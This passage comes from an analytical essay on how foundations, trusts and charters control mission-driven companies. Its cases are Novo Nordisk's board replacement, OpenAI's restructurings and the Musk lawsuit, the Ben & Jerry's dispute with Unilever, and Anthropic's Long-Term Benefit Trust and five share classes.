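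The foundation's majority lets it elect the company's directors but usually not change the company's rules alone. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* states that amendments need two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. With 28% of the capital, the foundation could meet the capital requirement alone only if the other investors at the meeting held no more than about 14% of the company's capital. Otherwise it needs some of their support, and they can never amend anything without the foundation. Founders who copy the unequal votes without the capital requirement would give the controlling owner much more power than Novo's foundation has.

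### The foundation replaces the board

In 2025 the foundation used its votes in a real conflict. Novo Nordisk had briefly been Europe's most valuable company, but it lost ground in the United States to Eli Lilly and to cheap copies of its drugs. In May the board announced it was removing the chief executive. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and now chaired the foundation, joined the board as an observer and pushed for a quick succession. The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and soon announced plans to cut 11% of the workforce.

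The board then proposed adding a few directors with new skills while otherwise maintaining continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change to the board at once. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) reports that the company's shares had fallen 56% in a year and that Sørensen called the board's slowness to react "a huge failure".

On 21 October the company's chair, Helge Lund, announced that the board and the foundation could not agree. Novo Nordisk (2025) explained that the board had considered the foundation's voting majority and decided to call a shareholder meeting. Lund, his deputy and five independent directors did not stand for re-election. The foundation prevailed before shareholders voted because the directors knew they would be outvoted.

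On 14 November, shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). One shareholder-elected director stayed on, as did the four directors whom employees had chosen under Danish law. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors counted as independent.

Some large investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained, as Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025) had reported it would. Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the Californian teachers' pension fund planned to vote against. The new board still won over 90% approval, according to Reuters' *Novo Nordisk chair touts OTC future for Wegovy as top investor* (2025). That figure is weak evidence of outside support, since the foundation alone had 77% of the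 votes. Even with full turnout, 90% approval could mean that about 44% of the votes outside the foundation went against the board.

The more serious complaint was that Sørensen would chair both the foundation and the company. A foundation's chair is supposed to judge the company's chair, so he would be judging himself. He seemed to accept the point. BioSpace reported that he told analysts this was not the governance the foundation wanted for the future. He promised to stay as the company's chair for no more than two or three years, after which the foundation would go back to dealing with the company at arm's length. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, the layer between the foundation and the company, but kept the chair of the foundation.

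Novo Nordisk's board became more independent in 2026. At the annual meeting in March, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors, bringing the number of independent members to five of the eight that shareholders elect (Novo Nordisk, 2026). The company's workforce had by then fallen to about 68,800, from about 78,500 the previous November.

Results also improved. In November 2026 Novo Nordisk forecast that full-year sales and operating profit would change by between −2% and +2%, having earlier warned of falls of up to 6%. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) attributes much of the optimism to the company's new pill. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports that third-quarter operating profit, adjusted for unusual items and at constant exchange rates, rose by 27%. Without the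 adjustment it fell by 9%, because the company wrote down an experimental drug and some manufacturing assets.

The previous board deserves some of the credit for this. The pill went on sale in the United States early in the year, within months of the new directors' election, so its development must have begun before they arrived. The previous board had also appointed Doustdar, who announced the job cuts before that board left. Nobody knows whether replacing the board more gradually would have produced the same recovery.

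The dispute shows that the foundation's control was real and that it could replace most of a board within a month. It is much weaker evidence that a foundation will protect a public purpose against commercial pressure, because here the foundation itself applied that pressure by pushing the company to compete harder.

### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will perform badly. Managers should grow lazy or wasteful because nobody with their own money at stake controls the foundation, and the foundation also keeps much of its wealth in one business. Thomsen (1996) tested this in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, using the accounts of a sample drawn from Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992. He compared foundation-owned companies with those owned by individuals or families and those with widely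 dispersed shares. To his surprise, the foundation-owned companies did slightly better than both other groups.

Later work used more data. A project at Copenhagen Business School mapped all Danish industrial foundations and the companies they own, with help from the national statistics office. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data and found that foundations kept their holdings longer than other kinds of owner. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

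In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen says that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies, and he credits owners who care more about whether the company thrives than about short-term profit. Part of the gap probably has other causes. A foundation that can't sell its shares protects its company from takeover, and many datasets record a takeover as the end of a company even when the business continues under a new owner. Low debt also makes a company less likely to go bankrupt, whoever owns it. Foundation ownership may well lead companies to borrow less, which would make low debt part of its benefit, but companies with other owners could borrow less too.

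Selection is a bigger problem. Founders don't choose at random which companies to give away, and few would set up a foundation to own a business about to fail. By Zeiss's own figures, its return on sales reached 44% in 1880, nine years before its foundation existed, and was down to 9% by 1903. The decline doesn't show that the foundation did any harm, since young companies with a new product often earn unusually high margins. But a study could easily credit the foundation with success that came before it. The Carlsberg Foundation's page describes a project that will match foundation-owned companies around the world with similar ones under other owners. This should help, although matching on size and industry can't capture what made a founder willing to give the company away.

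It is also unclear whether foundations rarely dismiss managers because they are patient and choose well, or because they tolerate mediocre executives whom other owners would replace. The slightly better profits of foundation-owned companies favour the first explanation, at least on average. But they do not show whether foundations are good at the rare decision to intervene. Novo's foundation intervened only after the company's share price had collapsed.

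Danish foundations and their companies face some outside checks, so critics exaggerate when they say that a board that chooses its own members answers to nobody. A public authority approves the foundation's articles, employees elect some of the company's directors, and if the company is listed, everybody can see its share price fall when investors are unhappy. But none of these outsiders chooses the foundation's board. Novo Nordisk's shareholders could vote against Sørensen as chair of the company, but had no vote on whether he chaired the foundation. A board that chooses its own members can also change slowly as they pick successors who resemble them, even if no single appointment looks wrong.

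Thomsen writes in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership requires "exceptional leadership and robust governance". Founders should take this as a warning, because a structure that needs exceptional leaders offers the least protection when its leaders are ordinary, which is when people most need it.

### Control of a company that keeps raising money

Whether foundation ownership suits AI developers depends first on capital. Zeiss grew for decades under a foundation that owned it outright. The company puts its average growth in cash flow between 1862 and 1905 at about 14.5% a year, which is excellent for an optics firm but too slow for a developer trying to stay at the frontier. An AI developer has to pay for computing power long before it earns the money back, and a foundation whose only large asset is the company can't fund that spending.

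Unequal voting rights solve part of this problem. Suppose a foundation starts with the whole company, and at each funding round new investors receive a fifth of the enlarged capital. With one vote per share, the foundation loses its majority in the fourth round. If its shares carry ten times the votes of the new ones, it keeps control for ten rounds and loses it in the eleventh, when its stake drops to 8.6%. A share with votes but no economic rights, such as Anthropic's founders' share, can remove even this limit.

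Investors who can't outvote the foundation can still bargain over each new funding round or refuse to take part, and a developer may need their money to build its next data centre. Novo Nordisk can largely ignore such threats because it makes large profits, but a developer that will run out of cash within a year can't, whatever its articles provide. Settling the rules early matters even more for this structure than for other charters, because founders can give the foundation only the shares they still own. But the Danish evidence comes mostly from established businesses, so it applies less well to a company that adopts the structure early.

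An AI developer's foundation would also need a more carefully defined purpose. The first aim of Novo's foundation is to give its companies a stable basis for their commercial and research work, and its grants depend on how well they do. For a drug company, these aims seldom conflict. An AI developer might have to delay a profitable model, or stop training one, to avoid harming people who have no stake in the company. A foundation that depends on the company's success would then lose income by restraining it. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem. The charter should therefore specify which aim takes priority, and the foundation should hold enough other assets to keep working if the company earns nothing for several years.

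Foundations can also be too slow to act. Novo Nordisk must give at least three weeks' notice of a shareholder meeting, so its foundation can replace directors who make a dangerous decision but probably can't stop the decision itself. To stop a release that takes only days to plan, an AI company's foundation would need a direct veto or its own directors already on the board.

Abbe's employment rules may be easier to copy than his ownership structure, because they don't depend on who supplies the capital. A developer could write into its charter that staff who report a safety problem keep their pay, and that the company cannot bar anyone it can dismiss from working elsewhere. The people these rules protect would know when the company broke them and would have a reason to sue.

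## Who can enforce a stated purpose

Zeiss's workers could sue over an unpaid pension, but a broad public purpose has no comparable group to enforce it. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, says its mission is to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. If OpenAI betrayed this mission, everybody might lose something, but nobody could sue just because they were one of the intended beneficiaries.

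A purpose therefore binds leaders only if someone has standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim), learns of the breach in time and cares enough to act. Under American law, the main candidates are shareholders, attorneys general, donors and the parties to a contract.

### Four possible enforcers

Under Delaware's public benefit corporation law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the company's stated purpose. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Listing therefore makes a large company far easier to sue, since $2 million is only 0.002% of a company worth $100 billion. A few wealthy critics of a listed AI company could buy enough shares to sue.

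Winning a lawsuit would be harder. Under the Delaware Code, directors do not have a conflict of interest merely because they own shares in the company. Without a conflict, failing to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who won might get a court order but no money from the directors. Most shareholders also have little reason to sue over a neglected purpose, since neglecting it may raise their returns.

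A charity has no shareholders, so the state's attorney general usually enforces its purpose on the public's behalf. An attorney general can demand documents, object to a sale of the charity's assets and ask a court to remove its directors. But the office rarely has the staff to watch every charity. In California and Delaware the attorney general is also an elected politician, who may put issues that are more popular with voters ahead of a dispute over a nonprofit's mission.

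Donors often know a charity better and care about it more. But American courts traditionally don't let donors enforce the purpose of a completed gift unless a statute or the terms of the gift give them a continuing right.

The parties to a contract have standing to enforce it even if they hold no shares or public office. But they can also agree to change or waive it. Courts tend to respond to a breach by awarding money for a proven loss, which is a better remedy for a missed payment than for a decision that slightly increased the danger to the public.

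### OpenAI's four structures

OpenAI has had three structures since 2015 and abandoned a fourth before adopting it.

| Structure | Who controls the business | What investors can earn | What the nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Nothing | Everything |
| 2019 capped-profit company | The nonprofit's board | Up to a fixed multiple of their investment | Whatever remains above the caps |
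| December 2024 plan, abandoned | The company's own board and shareholders | No limit | A minority of the shares |
| October 2025 public benefit corporation | The nonprofit, which appoints every director | No limit | 26% of the shares |

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit registered in Delaware and based in California. It promised to do research for everyone's benefit, without needing to make a financial return. The board chose its own members, so only the directors and the two states' attorneys general could readily enforce that promise.

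OpenAI's nonprofit received about $130 million in donations in total, far less than large models cost to train. In March 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors, kept control of that company and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get up to $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

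OpenAI also tried to limit conflicts of interest among the nonprofit's directors. Only a minority of them could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The cap on investors' returns was so high that it would rarely have affected anyone's behaviour. It limited what they could earn from an extraordinary success, but gave them no reason to go slowly with a dangerous model.

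By 2024 OpenAI needed much more capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who invested $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. On 27 December OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would get shares and run charitable programmes in areas such as health and education.

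Former employees, academics and charities urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk, who was already suing to stop the change. But the attorneys general were the only possible plaintiffs whose standing nobody disputed, so OpenAI could hardly go ahead over their objections. This is good evidence that a public enforcer can change the outcome.

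OpenAI completed its revised restructuring in October 2025, leaving its foundation with 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a memorandum with California's attorney general preserves the foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs a majority of the votes to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's foundation has a special right to do so regardless of the size of its stake, so it keeps control even if new share issues dilute that stake.

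The restructuring also abolished the caps, and whether the foundation got a fair price for them depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In a simplified version of the old terms, suppose the caps on everybody else's returns added up to *C* and the company eventually paid out *V*. The foundation would have received *V* − *C* if *V* was larger than *C*, and nothing otherwise. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* = *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35*C*, so the foundation does better under the new terms unless payouts exceed the combined caps by more than about 35%. This calculation leaves out future dilution and a warrant that gives the foundation extra shares if the company's value rises steeply. The foundation gave up most of a very large but unlikely payout in exchange for a share of any success, which is a sensible trade for an ordinary charity but less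 obviously so for one that exists because its founders thought AI might transform the world economy.

### What California and Delaware obtained

The attorneys general set several conditions for not opposing the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This replaces the balancing of interests that Delaware law requires of other public benefit corporations. The company must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes.

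The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board.

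In July 2026, OpenAI named two bank chief executives to its boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback. He serves on the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote, so he and Kolter are the two separate directors that Delaware required.

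In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Few new directors write this about the company they are about to oversee, and his appointment is some evidence that the foundation will accept critics. He also wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

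Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. That seems right, because the foundation can replace the company's whole board, its committee can stop a release, and two states can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. An ordinary public benefit corporation has none of these protections.

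Aprill worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Suppose the safety committee halted a model and the company released it anyway. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee could appeal to the foundation's board, which could dismiss the company's directors, who could dismiss the chief executive. But many of the foundation's directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves from the company's board, perhaps over a release they had supported. Kolter and Christiano alone could not make the foundation's board act. The foundation would also lose a great deal of money if the company's value fell.

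Directors who serve on both the foundation's board and the company's know what the company is planning, whereas an entirely separate foundation might learn of a release from the news. But observers can supply much of that knowledge without having to defend the company's decisions as their own.

If the foundation failed to act, the attorneys general could. But they had the most leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed their agreement to complete a deal. Now they would have to notice a breach and prove it, and Aprill points out that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed. The settlement probably protects the mission well against an open attempt to abandon it, such as another plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it offers much less protection against a long series of individually defensible commercial decisions that nobody reports to either state.

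### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its largest early donors, sued to enforce its original purpose. He argued that OpenAI had accepted tens of millions of dollars from him for a charity and then built a business for private gain. He could afford a long lawsuit and had helped run the organisation. He also owned a competing AI developer, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which its board rejected.

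In March 2025 the judge refused to stop the restructuring before a trial. A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A losing plaintiff can appeal the judge's rulings on the law, but appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

A jury decides one dispute and sets no precedent, so the verdict does not mean that donors can never enforce a charity's purpose. Musk started from an unusually weak position because no formal gift agreement set out what would happen if OpenAI stopped operating purely as a nonprofit. He had to argue largely from emails and conversations, although a written agreement would have cost very little in 2015.

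Elon Musk's rivalry with OpenAI makes his lawsuit against it harder to judge. A competitor may be the only private person with both the means and the motive to sue a company this large, and the claim could still be correct. But a competitor gains if the lawsuit badly damages the company, whether or not the mission benefits. Founders who want a reliable private enforcer should choose one in advance instead of waiting for someone to volunteer.

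### Ben & Jerry's: a board that could decide but not sue

In April 2000 the directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's approved a takeover by the consumer-goods group Unilever, which valued the deal at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on political causes for years, and the sale agreement created an independent board to protect this "social mission" under the new owner.

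Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues one side of the later lawsuit but quotes much of the agreement. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Unilever controlled everything else, including the choice of chief executive, although it had to consult the board in good faith.

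The arrangement seems to have worked for two decades. The memorandum credits the board with saving a factory in Vermont and resisting cheaper ingredients. It also quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time, who called the board permanent and added, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and Ben & Jerry's board sued. Just Food reported that a judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. In the settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make charitable payments. But the ice cream stayed on sale across Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel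 boycott*. In that case, shareholders complained that Unilever had not told investors about the boycott soon enough. A judge dismissed it, but it shows that shareholders may go to court to protect their money from a company's purpose as well as to protect the purpose itself.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They accused it of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza or criticised President Trump, and later of ousting a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

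In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as Magnum. The memorandum alleges that within days Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's board. They included a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

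The directors say this amounts to removal, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour. She is suing both companies for defamation. Even if the accusations are true, they could also be convenient for Magnum, so the personal dispute doesn't settle whether Magnum kept to the agreement.

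Most of the directors' claims failed because the board was not a party to that agreement. *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022) includes the agreement's title page, which names only Ben & Jerry's, Unilever's subsidiary Conopco and a company called Vermont All Natural Expansion Company. The directors therefore tried to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, which was a party but by then belonged to the defendants.

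On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel ruled that the directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, and dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, quotes his finding that the agreement "outlined exhaustively" the board's powers, which did not include suing for the company. He acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors had argued that only the owner, the chief executive it appoints, and the board could sue for the company. If the board could not, any suit against the owner would have to come from the owner itself or its appointee.

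Two claims about missed payments survived in full, and the directors can still challenge the eligibility rules. That challenge matters to other founders because a ban on removing directors does little to protect them if the owner can change who qualifies to serve.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, so the mission has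 not simply disappeared. But they know what happened to their predecessors, and may be more cautious about which disputes they have with Magnum.

The old foundation says it received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. It has now lost that funding and will suspend operations on 31 December 2026 unless it wins in court (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026).

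### Giving an AI company's purpose an enforcer

OpenAI's foundation is in a much stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was, because it can dismiss the company's directors, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board had to persuade an owner or a court. OpenAI's safety committee is in a weaker position than the foundation because, like the Ben & Jerry's board, it can veto particular decisions but depends on others to make the company comply.

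A few sentences in the founding agreement could close most of this gap. The agreement can make the independent body a party or give it the right to sue in its own name. It can also require the company to pay for the body's lawyers and set membership qualifications that nobody can change without the body's consent. The agreement behind Anthropic's trust should be written with the same care, since it matters there too who may enforce the terms.

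Investors may reasonably fear that a body with its own lawyers would go to court over every disagreement. The agreement can address this by limiting lawsuits to a short list of breaches, such as ignoring a veto, withholding information or removing a member. Founders will win such terms most easily when several investors are competing. According to the memorandum, Unilever accepted the independent board in 2000 as a condition of its winning bid.

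Even with a clear right to sue, a court ruling would often come too late for AI. The Ben & Jerry's directors waited 21 months to learn that they could not bring most of their claims, and by then they had lost their seats. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time. A body that oversees releases therefore also needs a power it can use without going to court. For example, the company could make the body's approval one of the approvals staff need before they can release a model.

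An enforcer can't hold a company to its purpose without knowing what the company is doing. Delaware law lets a public benefit corporation's charter require it to report on its purpose publicly, to do so more often than every two years, and to obtain certification from an outside body. A developer could adopt all three requirements at little cost. Shareholders, attorneys general and journalists could then compare its promises with its actions, and staff could point out anything the reports left out.

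## A trust that appoints most of the board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies mainly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect the company's purpose. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors. If those directors neglect the purpose, the trustees can replace them without convincing a judge. How well this protects the purpose depends on who can take the power away and whether the trustees would use it against people they work with.

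### The argument from harm to outsiders

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it justified it by citing externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can ask for prices and terms that reflect how the deal affects them, but the general public cannot. The company argued that ordinary corporate governance serves outsiders worse as externalities grow. It expected AI's externalities to be unprecedented, ranging from national security risks and economic disruption to threats to humanity, along with enormous benefits to health and safety. Laws and social norms restrain other industries that can do this much damage, but they had not yet caught up with AI.

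Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but that status leaves the power to elect, remove and sue directors with shareholders. Anthropic meant the trust to make directors somewhat accountable for the public's interests too. The trust would be "a different kind of stockholder", voting to further the company's purpose instead of to enrich itself.

Anthropic intended the trust for extreme situations. Directors appointed by the trust could, for example, make sure that managers tested a future model for catastrophic risks, or secured it against foreign governments, instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. It argued that safety and commercial success usually support each other, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue.

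This is a good argument for not letting shareholders choose the whole board, but a weaker one for letting these trustees choose most of it. People who might suffer from Anthropic's decisions don't elect the trustees and can't remove them. Unlike most shareholders, the trustees have no financial reason to ignore the public, but outsiders still have to rely on the trustees' judgment and character.

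### From committee to purpose trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company had two years to look for candidates and have lawyers check the design for weaknesses. At the end of its third large round, Anthropic amended its charter to create a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. The same deal let investors who joined in that round or later elect a director of their own.

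Morley, Berger and Simmerman worked on the trust's legal design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and they explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse the property. A purpose trust has none, so its founding agreement has to name someone else to enforce its terms. Anthropic's agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough.

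Members of the public are not on that list. Shareholders have reason to sue trustees who sacrifice profits too readily, but little reason to sue trustees who do nothing. The enforcement terms therefore protect investors from an overactive trust much better than they protect the public from a passive one. However, the trust is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board was, because it owns the share that elects the directors and can vote without the company's cooperation.

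The trustees could elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money. They would elect a majority within four years regardless of how much it raised. Anthropic said it delayed their majority because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects society more and needs more checks.

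The trustees also have a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors before the company acts, but no power to veto the action. The trustees can also request any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse if, for example, a request would expose confidential customer information or cost far more than the benefit would justify.

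Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because each trustee regularly faces the judgment of the others. Short terms could also make trustees cautious, since a trustee who wanted to dismiss a popular director would need the support of colleagues who could decline to re-elect them a few months later.

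The designers provided three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the directors. Without this limit, the trustees could choose a board and then agree with it to enlarge their own powers. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can make changes without the trustees' consent, and the required share rises as the trust's power grows.

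### Five classes of shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that shares cost $83 in the offering and that the company expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. The unusual governance evidently did not deter investors, although nobody knows what they would have paid for shares with ordinary voting power.

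Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares. Most of them separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, with 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
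| T | The trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The founders' Class F share is the largest change from the 2023 design. It carries 0.501*n* / 0.499 votes, or about 1.004*n*, where *n* is the total number of Class A votes. The founders therefore keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. Ordinary shares would not have given them control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

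The founders can also keep control after giving away most of their holdings. Lichtenberg reports that each of them owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. He also reports that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%. After the pledged donations, they will own about 2% and still have at least 50.1% of the general votes. Owning so little reduces their financial reason to put profit before safety, but they would also bear little of the financial loss from a bad decision.

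A majority of the founders who remain in the holding company decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Four of the seven could therefore leave without ending the arrangement, and two of the remaining three could then decide every general shareholder vote.

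When the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Class A shareholders will then be able to win the three seats that the trust does not fill, but probably not all in the same year. The trust's share has no expiry date, so a buyer who won all three seats would still face four directors chosen by the trustees. The trust could therefore become most powerful long after its designers are gone.

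Employees got a vote too. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee vote as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. It may matter most in decisions about the trust itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, neither group can do it alone, and employees have a constitutional role that staff at most companies lack.

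The employees' vote might not restrain the founders much, though, because employees work for the founders and many have a large part of their wealth in the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of its staff threatened to leave unless he returned. But people who joined Anthropic because of its purpose might refuse to weaken the trust, particularly if the trustees had just objected to something the staff also considered dangerous.

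Anthropic also put those 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. They are Class N shares, so the fund will have a great deal of money for public purposes but no voting influence over the company.

### One election and one resolution

Suppose the Class A shares carry 499 votes and the founders' share carries 501. The board has seven seats. As Stokel-Walker explains, the trust appoints and removes four directors, and the founders control the election of the other three.

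Suppose one of the trust's seats is vacant. The trustees look for candidates, ask the company for any information they need, and use the single Class T share to elect the person they choose. None of the 1,000 general votes counts in this election, so the founders can't defeat the candidate even if every other shareholder agrees with them.

The founders may have some influence earlier in the process. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee, the directors who normally vet board candidates. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. Her seat matters little if the committee can only advise the trustees, but if they need its approval, a founder has a say over who may join the majority that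 is supposed to oversee the founders.

An election for one of the other three seats works differently. Suppose large investment funds put up a rival candidate who wins every Class A vote, including those of the founders' own Class A shares. The rival still loses by 499 votes to 501 if the founders vote their special share for the sitting director. But if three founders support the rival, three oppose the rival and one abstains, the 501 votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A rival with 60% of the Class A votes then also gets 60% of the founders' 501 votes, and wins by about 600 to 400. Public investors can therefore decide the election only when the founders are divided.

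Suppose a shareholder proposes a resolution asking Anthropic to publish its agreement with the trust. The trust has no vote on it, because the Class T share carries no votes on general matters. Holders of 80% of the Class A votes support the resolution, but the founders oppose it and it fails by 601 votes to 399. The official result would look like a comfortable defeat despite the Class A support. Anthropic could prevent that misunderstanding by reporting the result for each class separately. Shareholder resolutions in the United States are usually only advisory, so the board could ignore this one even if it passed.

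The founders and the trustees thus control different decisions. The founders can't elect a fourth director, and the trustees can't pass a shareholder resolution.

### How the trustees have used their power

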